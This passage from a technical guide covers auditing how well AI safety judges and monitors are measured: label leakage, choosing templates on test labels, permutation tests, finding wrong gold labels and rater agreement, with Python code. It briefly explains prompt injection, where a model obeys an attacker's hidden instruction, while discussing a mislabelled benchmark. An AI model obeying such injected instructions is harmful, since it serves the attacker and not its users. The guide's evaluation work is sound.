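This difference alone doesn't prove circularity, because the two groups of benchmarks cover different tasks. Six of the eight validated benchmarks are about unsupported claims or privacy, while the unvalidated group includes most of the jailbreak, deception and prompt-injection benchmarks, which may be easier for Jev. Four of the 20 unvalidated benchmarks get their labels from a rule instead of a model, and Jev's AUROC was above 0.95 on all four. Without them, the median AUROC for unvalidated labels is 0.906,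 which removes more than half of the difference. Jev's highest AUROC on a validated benchmark was 0.993 on StrongREJECT, whose labels come from an LLM judge.

A better test is to compute the judge's AUROC twice on the same responses, once against the model's labels and once against human labels. Using an unrelated model as the second labeller is less informative, because a drop in AUROC could mean either that the original labels were circular or that the new labeller makes more random errors.

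In a 54-item pilot, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compared three judge models, including one in a "circular self-grading condition", and found failures outside that condition as well. The pilot could not show what caused the differences between judges, because size, instruction-following ability and independence from the tested models all varied together.

### Choosing on the test labels

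A team usually tries several templates and may train several versions of a judge. If it picks the template or version with the highest AUROC on the test set and reports that AUROC, the figure will be too high on average, because part of the lead comes from chance in those particular records. Choosing the score direction from the labels, as in the previous section, is an example of this with only two options.

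UB-GOLD keeps the checkpoint (saved state of the model) with the best test result. In their audit of graph anomaly detectors, Lu and Yan compared this checkpoint's AUROC with that of the final checkpoint from the same training run. Across 12 detectors and nine datasets, choosing the checkpoint with the test labels raised AUROC by an average of 5.12 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The UB-GOLD paper reports tuning settings on the test AUROC and describes the results as upper bounds. It doesn't mention the checkpoint rule, so an auditor would have to find that in the code. Using test labels this way is common in this field. Of 14 other code bases that Lu and Yan examined, eight used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings.

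Some of the gain may be real, since a checkpoint that does well on the test set may also do well on new data. To measure how much, Lu and Yan split each test set in half 200 times, chose a checkpoint on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen checkpoints beat the final ones by 2.86 points on graphs not used to choose them. Choosing and reporting on the same half added another 3.64 points, which should not be expected on new data. The two gains add up to 6.50 points, more than 5.12, probably because AUROCs are noisier on half a test set, so chance raises the chosen checkpoint's score more.

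The results varied by detector. InfoGraph-IF kept a gain of 8.44 points on the separate graphs. For SIGNET, the chosen checkpoints were 1.45 points worse than the final ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

Repeated training runs create the same bias. Reporting the best of three runs instead of their mean raised the final-checkpoint AUROC by 2.57 points.

When nobody is training the judge, the choice is usually among questions or templates. Guo and colleagues had 15 to 40 ways of turning Jev's answers into a score on each benchmark. Picking the best one using the same items they reported results on would have overstated the AUROC by a median of 0.014. The overstatement reached 0.13 on two sets with 43 and 44 items, while its median was 0.008 on 16 larger and more balanced sets.

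Even a small overstatement can matter when the claimed improvement is small. Questions written specially for a benchmark beat the generic ones by a median of only 0.006 on separate items, and using the evaluation items to choose them would have overstated their performance by 0.008.

### Shuffling the labels and choosing again

A permutation test shuffles the labels many times, as in the earlier check for a lost pairing. It can also detect selection bias, but only if the auditor repeats the selection for every shuffle.

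Suppose a team tries twenty templates on 20 harmful and 80 benign responses and reports the highest AUROC. If none of the templates can distinguish harmful from benign responses, each AUROC is 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.07. If the templates' scores are also unrelated, the reported AUROC will average about 0.64.

If an auditor then shuffles the labels and recomputes the AUROC of the winning template, it will be 0.5 on average. The template won because its scores matched the real labels by chance, which gives it no advantage on shuffled ones. Only about 3% of shuffles would give it 0.64 or more, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that it works. If the auditor instead computes all twenty AUROCs for every shuffle and takes the highest, the results average 0.64, which shows that the reported figure is what chance would produce.

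Lu and Yan repeated this choice with 200 random shuffles of the test labels. For each shuffle, they picked the checkpoint with the highest AUROC and subtracted the final checkpoint's AUROC on the same shuffled labels. The gain averaged 3.80 points, even though no checkpoint is better than another at predicting random labels. The same calculation with the real labels gave a gain of 5.32 points, which differs from 5.12 because this check used eight of the nine datasets and three training runs.

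The 3.80 points are an upper limit on how much of the 5.32 points chance could add under UB-GOLD's own rule. The permutation check took the highest AUROC from the whole of training, whereas UB-GOLD stops checking most of its detectors once the AUROC has failed to improve for 30 evaluations. The split test sets give a better estimate, which is that about half of the gain came from choosing and reporting on the same graphs.

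*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) compares two permutation tests on the same shuffles, one that repeats a label-based choice for every shuffle and one that keeps it fixed. The cutoff for the top 5% of shuffled runs was 0.676 with the choice fixed and 0.715 with it repeated, so a result of 0.70 would look significant only with the choice fixed. Any other step that uses the labels also has to be repeated, including dividing the data into parts with similar shares of each class. In the same study, redrawing those parts for every shuffle moved the average from 0.471 to 0.499.

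The AUROCs of the shuffled runs don't always average 0.5, even without any selection. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) reran its whole pipeline on 100 shuffles, and the AUROCs centred near 0.40. This is a known bias of pooling predictions from several small test folds. An auditor should therefore compare the reported AUROC with the shuffled runs rather than with 0.5.

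A permutation test will miss some leaks. When a trained model's results look too good, *PRAISE* (2026) recommends shuffling the training labels and retraining, because an AUROC well above 0.5 then suggests a leak or a programming error. But this test would probably have missed the leak in Hegde's detector, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the number of solution steps. The retrained detector would score about 0.5 and pass.

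*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in one test on brain recordings, the AUROC was 0.836 with the real labels and averaged 0.503 over 100 shuffles. It cautions that such tests don't rule out every kind of leakage. To find a leaked column, someone has to inspect the judge's input.

### From the field list to separate prompts

The evaluation program should save the exact text of every request to the judge. The auditor can then list every field the judge saw and read a few requests in full, including any worked examples in the template, which may come from the test set. For fields other than the prompt and response, a table shows whether particular values give the label away:

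```python
for field in extra_fields:
    print(joined.groupby(field, dropna=False)["y"]
          .agg(["size", "mean"]))
```

The `dropna=False` option keeps blank values in the table, which matters because a blank can also reveal the label. A field is suspicious if most of its common values have a mean label of 0 or 1. Another test is to replace every prompt and response with the same placeholder, leave the other fields in place and run the judge again. If the AUROC is clearly above 0.5, those fields contain information about the label.

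The program should remove reference columns before it calls the judge. A list of allowed fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it automatically excludes any column that someone adds later:

```python
judge_inputs = records[["prompt", "response"]]
```

Before adding a field to that list, the team should confirm that a deployed monitor would have it. If that depends on the deployment, as with the list of secrets, the report should give the AUROC with and without the field.

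The label file needs a column that records the source of each label: a person, a rule, or a model with its version and prompt. The auditor can then check whether any labelling model shares a base model, training data or a prompt with the judge. If one does, people should relabel a sample of its records so that the auditor can compare the judge's AUROC on that sample under the model's labels and under the human labels.

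The team should choose templates on one set of prompts and report the AUROC on another. In the code below, *S* is an array of scores with one row per record and one column per template, *y* is an array of gold labels, and *prompt* identifies each record's prompt.

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.metrics import roc_auc_score
from sklearn.model_selection import GroupShuffleSplit

def aurocs(labels, scores):
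    return [roc_auc_score(labels, col) for col in scores.T]

split = GroupShuffleSplit(n_splits=1, test_size=0.5,
                          random_state=1)
choose, report = next(split.split(S, y, groups=prompt))
best = int(np.argmax(aurocs(y[choose], S[choose])))
print(roc_auc_score(y[report], S[report, best]))
```

The train-test split has to keep all responses to a prompt on the same side. Hegde's data had two attempts at each question, and an early version of the code could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Fixing this barely changed the detector's AUROC (0.752 before, 0.753 after), but the accuracy of a component that identified the type of error fell from 0.657 to 0.613.

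If the team has already chosen a template on the full test set, the auditor can repeat the choice on shuffled labels:

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
observed = max(aurocs(y, S))
shuffled = [max(aurocs(rng.permutation(y), S))
            for _ in range(1000)]
p = (1 + sum(s >= observed for s in shuffled)) / 1001
print(observed, np.mean(shuffled), p)
```

*Excess Separability* (2026) uses the same formula for *p* in a test for signs that a language model has already seen a benchmark. The test examines every layer of the model and picks the best layer again for each shuffle. Because the formula adds 1, a test with 100 shuffles can't give a *p* below about 0.01.

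The array *S* must include every template the team tried, not just those it kept. If the judge wasn't trained on the labels, its scores don't depend on them and it doesn't have to run again. If it was, it would need retraining for every shuffle. When all responses to a prompt share a label, the auditor should shuffle the labels between prompts, much as the EEG study shuffled diagnoses between patients and gave all of a patient's recordings the same diagnosis.

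A small *p* shows only that at least one template does better than chance. A good judge will easily pass this test even if the choice of template has inflated its AUROC, so the AUROC to report is still the one measured on the separate prompts.

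## Finding wrong gold labels

Wrong gold labels can make the AUROC wrong even when every score is paired with its own label and the labels are kept out of the judge's input. Finding them requires reading the texts, and few teams have time to reread a whole test set, so an auditor has to choose which records to check. Checking only the records where the judge and the label disagree is quick, but it makes the judge look better than it is.

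### Slips, faulty rules and missing facts

Some wrong labels are isolated mistakes that can be fixed by correcting a single record. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one such mistake in a question about the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The gold answer was 60 bytes, but the correct answer is 52.

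A faulty scoring rule does more damage. Suppose a rule meant to detect deference to the user actually detects wrong answers. Rerunning the rule will reproduce every label, even though many are wrong for the evaluator's purpose. Fixing them requires rewriting the rule and rescoring every record.

A label can also depend on a fact that is missing from the text the judge reads. Rereading the text won't show whether the label is right, because even a careful person would have to guess. If a deployed monitor would have the missing fact, the evaluator can add it to the judge's input. Otherwise the benchmark can't measure the judge, and the evaluator should disregard the judge's AUROC on it.

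Simple mistakes in the answer may account for only a minority of wrong gold labels. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected 106 of the 1,082 questions in a benchmark about long PDF documents and sorted the corrections by cause. Only 26 were sound questions with a wrong answer, such as a fall from 156 to 62 recorded as a change of 60.3% instead of −60.3%. Another 38 questions were broken or had two defensible readings, 16 had incomplete answers, and 16 had the wrong label for whether the document could answer them.

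The last ten had no recoverable answer because the benchmark came with a different document under the expected filename. The benchmark's own release introduced this join error, and an auditor who joined on the filename would still find a match for every record.

### Rules that measure something else

Guo and colleagues also used their detector, Jev, to look for faulty labels in their 44 benchmarks. They examined cases where Jev's confident predictions differed from the label, and this audit changed the status of eight benchmarks. Four had a defect in the scoring rule or the LLM judge, and the other four depended on annotations that Jev did not have access to.

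The clearest defect was in SycophancyEval, where the official label for sycophancy depended only on whether the tested model's answer was correct. Giving Jev the true answer greatly improved its AUROC on this label, but on a label for deferring to the user, its AUROC fell from moderately good to far below chance (see the section on leaks). An evaluator with only the official label would wrongly conclude that Jev is almost useless at detecting sycophancy and that giving it the true answer fixes the problem.

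The high share of positive labels was a clue that some were wrong. The label marked 123 of 150 responses (82%) as sycophantic, but the tested model had only about 2 billion parameters, and a model that small gets many questions wrong whatever the user believes.

Open-Prompt-Injection had a similar fault. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that a model processes, and the label should record whether the model followed it. The benchmark's rule records whether the model got the injected task right, so a model that obeys the attacker but gets the task wrong counts as safe. Guo and colleagues describe the resulting ranking as inverted. An auditor would normally suspect a reversed positive class, but flipping the scores here would improve the AUROC without fixing the labelling rule.

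The defects in the other two benchmarks involve LLM judges. In one, the judge that scores feedback on users' work applied its "no criticism" criterion inconsistently. In the other, AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, two judges with the same official prompt agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.05).

The four benchmarks with missing facts all come from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games. Their labels record the consequences that annotators attached to the option the tested model chose. Jev's input includes the scene and the options, but not those consequences. If opening a door leads to someone's death three scenes later, nothing in the input reveals it.

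A judge's confidence can help distinguish scattered labelling errors from a systematic problem. Across the benchmarks, Jev's median accuracy was 93% on the most confident half of its decisions, against 79% on all of them. But on the social-bias benchmarks, the most confident 10% of its decisions were all wrong. Those labels record whether a model's outputs for two demographic groups differ in a stereotyped way, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the generic question they gave the judge was about something else. Scattered errors would leave most of the confident decisions correct, so this result suggests that the labels and the judge's question don't match.

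Leaving out the defective benchmarks raised Jev's median AUROC from 0.886 to 0.905. Anyone can confirm the defects without relying on Jev, because the scoring code shows that a label depends only on correctness. This matters because Jev's own disagreements pointed to the defects, so leaving those benchmarks out could look self-serving. A disputed label on a single borderline text can't be confirmed this way.

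### Labels that a shortcut predicts

Labels can each be correct and still fail to test the intended skill. For example, the image-size rule described in the section on label errors predicts most of the labels in the chat part of MSSBench. Barrios and Barrios compared that rule with seven commercial models, and it beat four of them and tied with two.

The design of some benchmarks creates other shortcuts. In MOSSBench, the part an item belongs to determines its label. In HoliSafe, the label is supposed to depend on the photograph and the request together, but the best of 14 models had an AUROC of 0.914 without the photograph, and the best AUROC with it was 0.890.

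Their test is easy to adapt to text. If the gold labels are supposed to describe responses, the auditor can run the judge on the prompts alone. An AUROC close to the one with responses included suggests that the labels mostly separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. That separation may be partly legitimate, because harmful prompts get more harmful responses. Comparing harmful and benign responses to the same prompt removes the prompt as a cue.

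Barrios and Barrios also released a corrected part of MSSBench with 88 pairs of safe and unsafe scenes, on which the size rule does no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% there, against 88.4% on the original, and two other models scored almost the same on both versions. Those three models apparently hadn't relied on image size, but we couldn't have known that from the original labels alone.

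### Which records to re-check

Random sampling is the only common way of choosing records to reread that lets you directly estimate how many labels are wrong, but it finds wrong labels slowly. If 2% of labels are wrong, rereading 100 random records will turn up about two.

Wrong labels are much more common among records where the judge and the label disagree than among those where they agree. Guo and colleagues' results on StrongREJECT allow a direct comparison, because people had labelled all 1,360 responses. Jev and the benchmark's automated scorer disagreed on 116 responses, and the human labels matched Jev's on 57 of them (49%). The scorer made 87 errors in total, so the other 30 were among the 1,244 responses on which it agreed with Jev (2.4%). Checking only the disagreements would find about 20 times as many errors per record as checking the agreements, but it would miss about a third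 of the scorer's errors.

Another approach is to look for items on which many models contradict the gold answer. Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on 48,662 questions and flagged a question if at least half of the models with readable answers chose the same option and it differed from the gold answer. GPT-5.4, with web search limited to authoritative security sources, then checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions. It found that the gold answer was wrong in 238 (23.8%) and correct in 653 (65.4%). In the rest, either the result was uncertain or both the gold answer and the models' answer were wrong.

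About two thirds of the flags were false alarms, so agreement among a majority of models is poor evidence by itself. Models often share misconceptions. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models whose answers produced the flags, which could have biased it towards confirming them, though it had to cite sources. Two people checked 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46.

Some of the confirmed errors are debatable. For example, the official record for one software flaw has severity assessments from two agencies. The gold answer matches one assessment, and the models' answer matches the other.

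Berriche and colleagues warn that 23.8% is the precision of the flags, and that the benchmarks' overall error rate could be quite different. The 238 errors are about 0.5% of all the questions. If GPT-5.4's decisions are right, the overall rate is at least that high, and it could be higher because nobody checked the unflagged questions.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the better of two responses. They measured how the probability that a language model gave to the human choice changed after the model saw a similar conversation with its label, and they flagged the records with the most unusual changes. They then used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare each flagged record with the similar conversation that contradicted it most and identify which label, if any, was wrong.

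In the test set, they flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs. Gemini found fault with 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of random ones, so flagged pairs were only 1.7 times as likely to be judged faulty. Without the random sample, the 31.5% would have made the flags look much better at finding errors than they were. By Gemini's judgments, the whole test set would contain about 1,570 faulty pairs, of which the flags caught about 140, or 9%.

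Some of those pairs are probably labelled correctly. Song and colleagues repeated the check with two more models, and all three agreed on only 48% of the pairs. At least two models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. Choosing the better of two chatbot responses is partly a matter of taste, and the models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

The method worked better on HelpSteer2, where people had graded responses from 0 to 4. Song and colleagues looked for similar responses with the same flaw but opposite grades, and their filter raised the yield from 4 of 70 pairs to 18 of 70.

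| How the records were chosen | Share found wrong | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Jev disagrees with the StrongREJECT scorer (Guo and colleagues) | 49% of 116 | 2.4% of agreements |
| Label conflicts with similar records, HH-RLHF test set (Song and colleagues) | 31.5% of 450 | 18.4% of random pairs |
| Grade conflicts with similar responses, HelpSteer2 (Song and colleagues) | 25.7% of 70 | 5.7% of unflagged pairs |
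| Half or more of the models give the same non-gold answer (Berriche and colleagues) | 23.8% of 998 | not measured |

These yields don't show which methods work better, because the datasets and the standards for "wrong" differ. People decided whether a label was wrong in the StrongREJECT row, and models decided in the others.

Models are an unreliable substitute for human readers in finding wrong gold labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks, including ImageNet-Hard, where human labels suggest that about 36% of the gold labels are wrong. In part of ImageNet-Hard, two model judges together found about two thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. In another benchmark, ImageNet-A, they found almost none.

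Its main finding is that selecting items because models fail on them also selects wrong labels. A safety team that builds a "hard" test set from its judge's past mistakes would also select wrong labels, so a low AUROC on that set could come from them as easily as from difficult texts.

A team can read every item in a small enough set. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' action records, two reviewers checked every record and a third settled disputes. They changed only five safe/unsafe labels, but 165 of the finer labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the harm. These corrections would hardly have changed an AUROC for safe against unsafe, but could have changed a breakdown by type of harm. The reviewers checked existing labels instead of assigning new ones, which may have made them less likely to disagree with a label.

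### Why checking only disagreements favours the judge

Suppose two labels in the ten-response set from the first section are wrong. Record 4 has a score of 0.70 and is labelled benign, but it is harmful. Record 3 has a score of 0.85 and is labelled harmful, but it is benign. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge's verdict contradicts the label on record 4 but agrees with the label on record 3.

| Labels corrected | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
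|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 24 | 0.875 |
| Record 4 only | 24 of 25 | 0.96 |
| Record 3 only | 16 of 21 | 0.762 |
| Both | 20 of 24 | 0.833 |

The true AUROC is 0.833. An auditor who rereads only the disagreements will correct record 4 and report 0.96, which is further from the true value than the original 0.875. The correction is right, but the auditor misses the record that the judge and the labeller both got wrong.

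This happens because changing a disputed label always turns a disagreement into an agreement, which raises the judge's measured accuracy and nearly always raises its AUROC. The label errors whose correction would lower the judge's accuracy are all among the items where the judge and the label agree.

On real records from StrongREJECT, Jev's accuracy is 93.5% if the human labels are correct. Its measured accuracy against the scorer's uncorrected labels was 91.5%, about two points too low, because some of the scorer's mistakes counted against Jev. Correcting only the 116 disagreements would raise the measured accuracy to 95.7%, about two points too high.

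Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in *AI Security Leaderboard*, comparing an automated jailbreak evaluator with human labels on 600 responses from four models. The two disagreed on 84 responses. In 74 of these, only the labeller had marked a jailbreak, and in the other 10, only the evaluator had. Reviewers then relabelled all 84 without seeing the evaluator's verdict or the original label.

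They changed 18 labels, 16 of them on apparent misses and two on apparent false alarms. The evaluator's miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%, and its false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3%. The labellers had marked five of GPT-5.5's responses as jailbroken and the evaluator had missed all five, but on rereading, none of them counted as a jailbreak.

Hiding the verdicts was good practice because it kept the reviewers from deferring to either side, but it doesn't fix the selection. The reviewers left the labels on the other 516 responses unchanged, and most of those responses had only one human label. Timm and colleagues had a second person label a fifth of the 600 responses. The kappa was 0.80, which implies that the two labellers differed on roughly one response in ten. Some of the 516 labels on which the two sides agreed are therefore probably wrong.

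A small number of such errors would undo the improvement. If 3% of the agreed labels were wrong in each class, about 6 agreed jailbreaks would be harmless and about 10 agreed harmless responses would be jailbreaks. The evaluator's miss rate would then be about 27%, and its false-positive rate would be 4.0%, higher than before the review.

*CourtGuard* (2026) describes a more one-sided check. The researchers reviewed examples that the benchmark labelled safe but their own judge flagged as policy violations, and changed a label if all three human auditors agreed with the judge's reasoning. The paper reports label-change rates of 14.67% for BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat, two common safety datasets.

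Requiring three votes makes the individual changes more credible. But the auditors considered the judge's argument when voting, and this procedure would never find items labelled harmful that should be labelled benign. The corrected labels may well be better than the originals for testing an unrelated judge, but they are biased in CourtGuard's favour.

### Adding a random sample of agreements

Reviewers should reread a random sample of the records where the judge and the gold label agree, along with the records where they disagree. The auditor should mix the two groups and hide the judge's scores and the old labels, so that reviewers can't tell which records are in dispute.

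Suppose a test set has 1,000 records, 300 labelled harmful and 700 benign. The judge's verdicts differ from 30 of the harmful labels and 50 of the benign ones, and match the other 920. The AUROC is 0.914, by the earlier formula for yes/no verdicts.

Reviewers reread all 80 disagreements and change 24 labels, 10 from harmful to benign and 14 from benign to harmful, which raises the AUROC to 0.941. They also reread 200 random agreements and change 6 labels, or 3%. At that rate, the 920 agreements contain about 28 wrong labels, more than the reviewers found among the disagreements. If the error rate is the same for harmful and benign labels, allowing for these errors lowers the AUROC to about 0.905, slightly below its value before the review.

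The estimate of 28 is uncertain because it rests on six errors. The Wilson interval, a confidence interval for a proportion that works well with small counts, gives an error rate between 1.4% and 6.4%. The corresponding AUROC is between about 0.87 and 0.92, so the whole range is below the 0.941 from rereading only the disagreements.

This table shows what other sample sizes would give if 3% of the sampled labels were wrong:

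| Agreements reread | Wrong labels found | 95% interval for the error rate | Wrong labels among all 920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 9 to 78 |
| 200 | 6 | 1.4% to 6.4% | 13 to 59 |
| 400 | 12 | 1.7% to 5.2% | 16 to 48 |

A sample of 200 is a reasonable start for a set of this size. A much smaller sample can be falsely reassuring, because finding no errors in 50 agreements is still compatible with an error rate of about 6%, or 55 wrong labels among the 920.

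When harmful records are rare, the auditor should again sample the two labels separately, for example by drawing 100 agreements from each. The auditor then needs to weight the results, because each reread record labelled harmful represents fewer records than each one labelled harmless.

The code below does the weighting. It assumes that *y_new* contains the reviewers' label for each reread record and is blank for the rest.

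```python
verdict = (joined["score"] >= 0.5).astype(int)
joined["disagree"] = verdict != joined["y"]

groups = joined.groupby(["disagree", "y"])
joined["weight"] = (groups["id"].transform("size")
                    / groups["y_new"].transform("count"))

reread = joined[joined["y_new"].notna()]
print(reread.groupby(["disagree", "y"])["y_new"]
      .agg(["size", "mean"]))
print(roc_auc_score(reread["y_new"], reread["score"],
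                    sample_weight=reread["weight"]))
```

The first output gives the number of records reread in each of the four groups and the share that reviewers called harmful. The second is an estimate of the AUROC under the reviewers' labels. Unlike the correction based on *a* and *b*, this estimate doesn't assume that label errors are unrelated to the judge's score. It requires some records from every nonempty group, chosen at random within the group. If there are too many disagreements to read, the auditor can sample those too, and the weights will adjust.

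The estimate uses only the reread records, so it is less precise than an AUROC over the full set. To measure that imprecision, the auditor can repeatedly resample the reread records within each group, keeping responses to the same prompt together, and recompute the estimate each time.

The auditor should also save the original label, the new label and the reason for every change. Zhang did this for nearly all of the 106 corrections, citing the page or showing the arithmetic, and also released the original file. Zhang left about 95 disputed answers unchanged because there was no proof they were wrong, and acknowledged that the benchmark's overall error rate would remain unknown without a random audit.

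## Re-deriving gold labels with several raters

A reviewer who rereads a disputed record can also mislabel it, and the auditor can't estimate the chance of that from a single new label. When several raters label the same records separately, their disagreements help the auditor estimate how often they make mistakes.

### The protocol

The first step is to write a rubric that defines "harmful" in a sentence or two and gives rules for borderline cases, where raters are most likely to disagree. For example, it should specify whether instructions are harmful if they work but carry a disclaimer, or if they wouldn't work. Under a similar rule in *ATBench*, a record is safe if an AI agent receives a malicious instruction but refuses or ignores it. The team should try the rubric on about 30 records from outside the test set, fix any rules that cause problems, and then freeze it. If a rule changes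 later, raters need to relabel the records it affects.

As in the previous section, the rating tool should hide the old label and the judge's score. It should also hide the name of the tested model and show exactly the text that the judge received. OpenAI did something similar when it checked SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, for broken tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), engineers formed their own view from the task, its tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis.

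*ATBench*'s reviewers could see the existing labels, and they changed the type of failure in 67 of 497 unsafe records (13%). When three other people labelled 50 of the unsafe records from scratch, their choice of failure type differed from the audited label 33% of the time. Part of the gap between 13% and 33% must come from the new raters' own mistakes, and some failure types are hard to tell apart. But the gap probably also reflects how much easier it is to accept an existing label than to choose the same one without seeing it.

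At least two raters should label every record without discussing it, and "cannot tell" should be one of the options. Without that option, raters have to guess, and a guess looks like any other label in the file. Raters should also note whether the text lacks a necessary fact or the rubric lacks a rule, because a missing fact may make the record unusable, while a missing rule is easy to fix.

The team should measure agreement before anyone discusses the disputed records. An adjudicator, who also shouldn't see the judge's score, then picks a label for each one and cites the rule behind it.

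The team should keep every original vote in its own row, along with the record, the rater, the rubric version and the reason. The final labels alone don't show whether a label was unanimous or whether one rater was much stricter than the others, and most of the calculations below need the individual votes.

### Two raters and a third, or a panel

The main alternative to *ATBench*'s arrangement, two reviewers with a third for disputes, is to have an odd number of raters label every record and take the majority vote. If each rater is right on 90% of records and their mistakes are independent, the arrangements compare as follows:

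| Arrangement | Average votes per record | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | 10% |
| Two raters, a third for disputes | 2.18 | 2.8% |
| Three raters, majority vote | 3 | 2.8% |
| Five raters, majority vote | 5 | 0.9% |

If three raters each mislabel 10% of records independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027) or all three are (0.1³ = 0.001), for a total probability of 0.028. Calling the third rater only when the first two disagree gives the same labels, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. The first two disagree on 18% of records, so this saves more than a quarter of the votes.

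The money saved could pay for a better adjudicator. An expert who is right on 98% of the disputes would reduce the share of wrong labels to 1.4%. Even a perfect adjudicator would leave 1% of labels wrong, because the first two raters make the same mistake on 1% of records and those records never reach adjudication. The advantage of a full panel is that each rater's error rates can be estimated, because every rater votes on every record.

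These figures depend heavily on the raters making independent mistakes. Suppose 5% of the records mislead every rater. One might be a confident recipe for a chemical weapon that only a chemist would recognize as nonsense. If each rater is still right on 90% of all records and their other mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.8% of records instead of 2.8%, and adding more raters can't bring this below 5%.

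Unanimity is also much weaker evidence in that case. If raters' mistakes were fully independent, only 0.14% of unanimous labels would be wrong. With the misleading records, 5.8% of unanimous labels are wrong, the same share as among all labels. An auditor can't detect this from the votes, because a unanimous vote looks the same whether the raters are right or wrong. The remedy is to have someone with different expertise check a sample of the unanimous records.

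### Cohen's kappa

Simple percentage agreement can be misleading, because two raters who call nearly everything benign will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same share of "harmful" votes but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

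Suppose two raters label 1,000 records:

| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: harmful | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| First rater: benign | 90 | 730 | 820 |

The two raters agree on 820 of 1,000 records, or 82%. Each calls 18% of the records harmful, so by chance they would agree on 0.18² + 0.82² = 70.5%. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705) = 0.39.

Two raters would produce these counts on average if each labelled 90% of harmful records and 90% of benign records correctly, their mistakes were independent, and 10% of the records were truly harmful. The same raters would have a very different kappa at another base rate. The last column below shows the AUROC that a judge with a true AUROC of 0.90 would get against one rater's labels, using the earlier label-error formula.

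| Truly harmful | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Judge's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 82% | 70.5% | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 2% | 82% | 79.5% | 0.12 | 0.56 |

In a real example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agreed on a yes-or-no finding for 53 of 60 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of the 53 agreements were "yes". When the researchers altered the data to split the agreements evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even be negative when observed agreement is high. For instance, if two raters both call the same 960 of 1,000 records benign and each calls a different 20 harmful, they agree on 96% of the records, but kappa is −0.02.

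A low kappa at a low base rate is a useful warning for someone auditing an AUROC, although medical statisticians often call it a paradox and treat it as a weakness of kappa. In the 2% row, each rater calls 116 records harmful and only 18 of them are, so the labels are useless for testing a judge even though 90% of them are right.

If two raters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, kappa is directly related to *a* and *b*, the error rates from the label-error formula. Writing T for a rater's true positive rate and F for the false positive rate:

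kappa = (T − F) × (1 − a − b)

Here *a* and *b* describe the labels of one such rater. T − F can't exceed 1, so *a* + *b* is at most 1 − kappa. Guo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.736 between the human annotators of the HarmBench validation set. Under these assumptions, *a* + *b* for a single annotator's labels is at most 0.26. It would be about 0.14 if half the responses were harmful and both kinds of mistake were equally common. A sum of 0.14 would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.84. Labels that combine the three annotators' votes should be better, unless the annotators make the same mistakes.

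The detector Jev had an average kappa of 0.748 with individual HarmBench annotators, about the same as the annotators had with each other. So Jev matches a typical annotator on that set, but this comparison can't show whether it is better than one, because a better judge's kappa would fall wherever an annotator was wrong.

A report should give the four counts as well as kappa, so that readers can check the calculation. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas of 0.78 and 0.71 between two models that checked generated images and videos. The percentages in the same table give kappas of about 0.71 and 0.66, however the disagreements are split between the two models. The difference wouldn't change any of the paper's conclusions, but readers couldn't have found it from kappa alone.

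The counts can also show that one rater is stricter than the other. In the example, each rater had 90 "harmful" votes that the other rejected. A split of 170 and 10 would give the same 82% agreement but would mean the raters apply the rubric differently. Revising the rule they read differently would probably settle many of those disputes.

Cohen's kappa handles only two raters. With more raters or missing votes, the usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) describes alpha and a related measure, Fleiss' kappa, as the most flexible for data in unordered categories. Alpha also works for ordered ratings such as 0 to 3. But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that alpha doesn't distinguish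 systematic bias from random error, so the auditor should still compare how often each rater votes "harmful".

The code below produces the table and kappa for two raters. It assumes one row per vote and stops with an error if anyone has voted twice on a record.

```python
import pandas as pd
from sklearn.metrics import cohen_kappa_score

wide = votes.pivot(index="id", columns="rater", values="vote")
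pair = wide[["rater_1", "rater_2"]]
both = pair[pair.isin(["harmful", "benign"]).all(axis=1)]

print(len(pair) - len(both))   # missing or "cannot tell"
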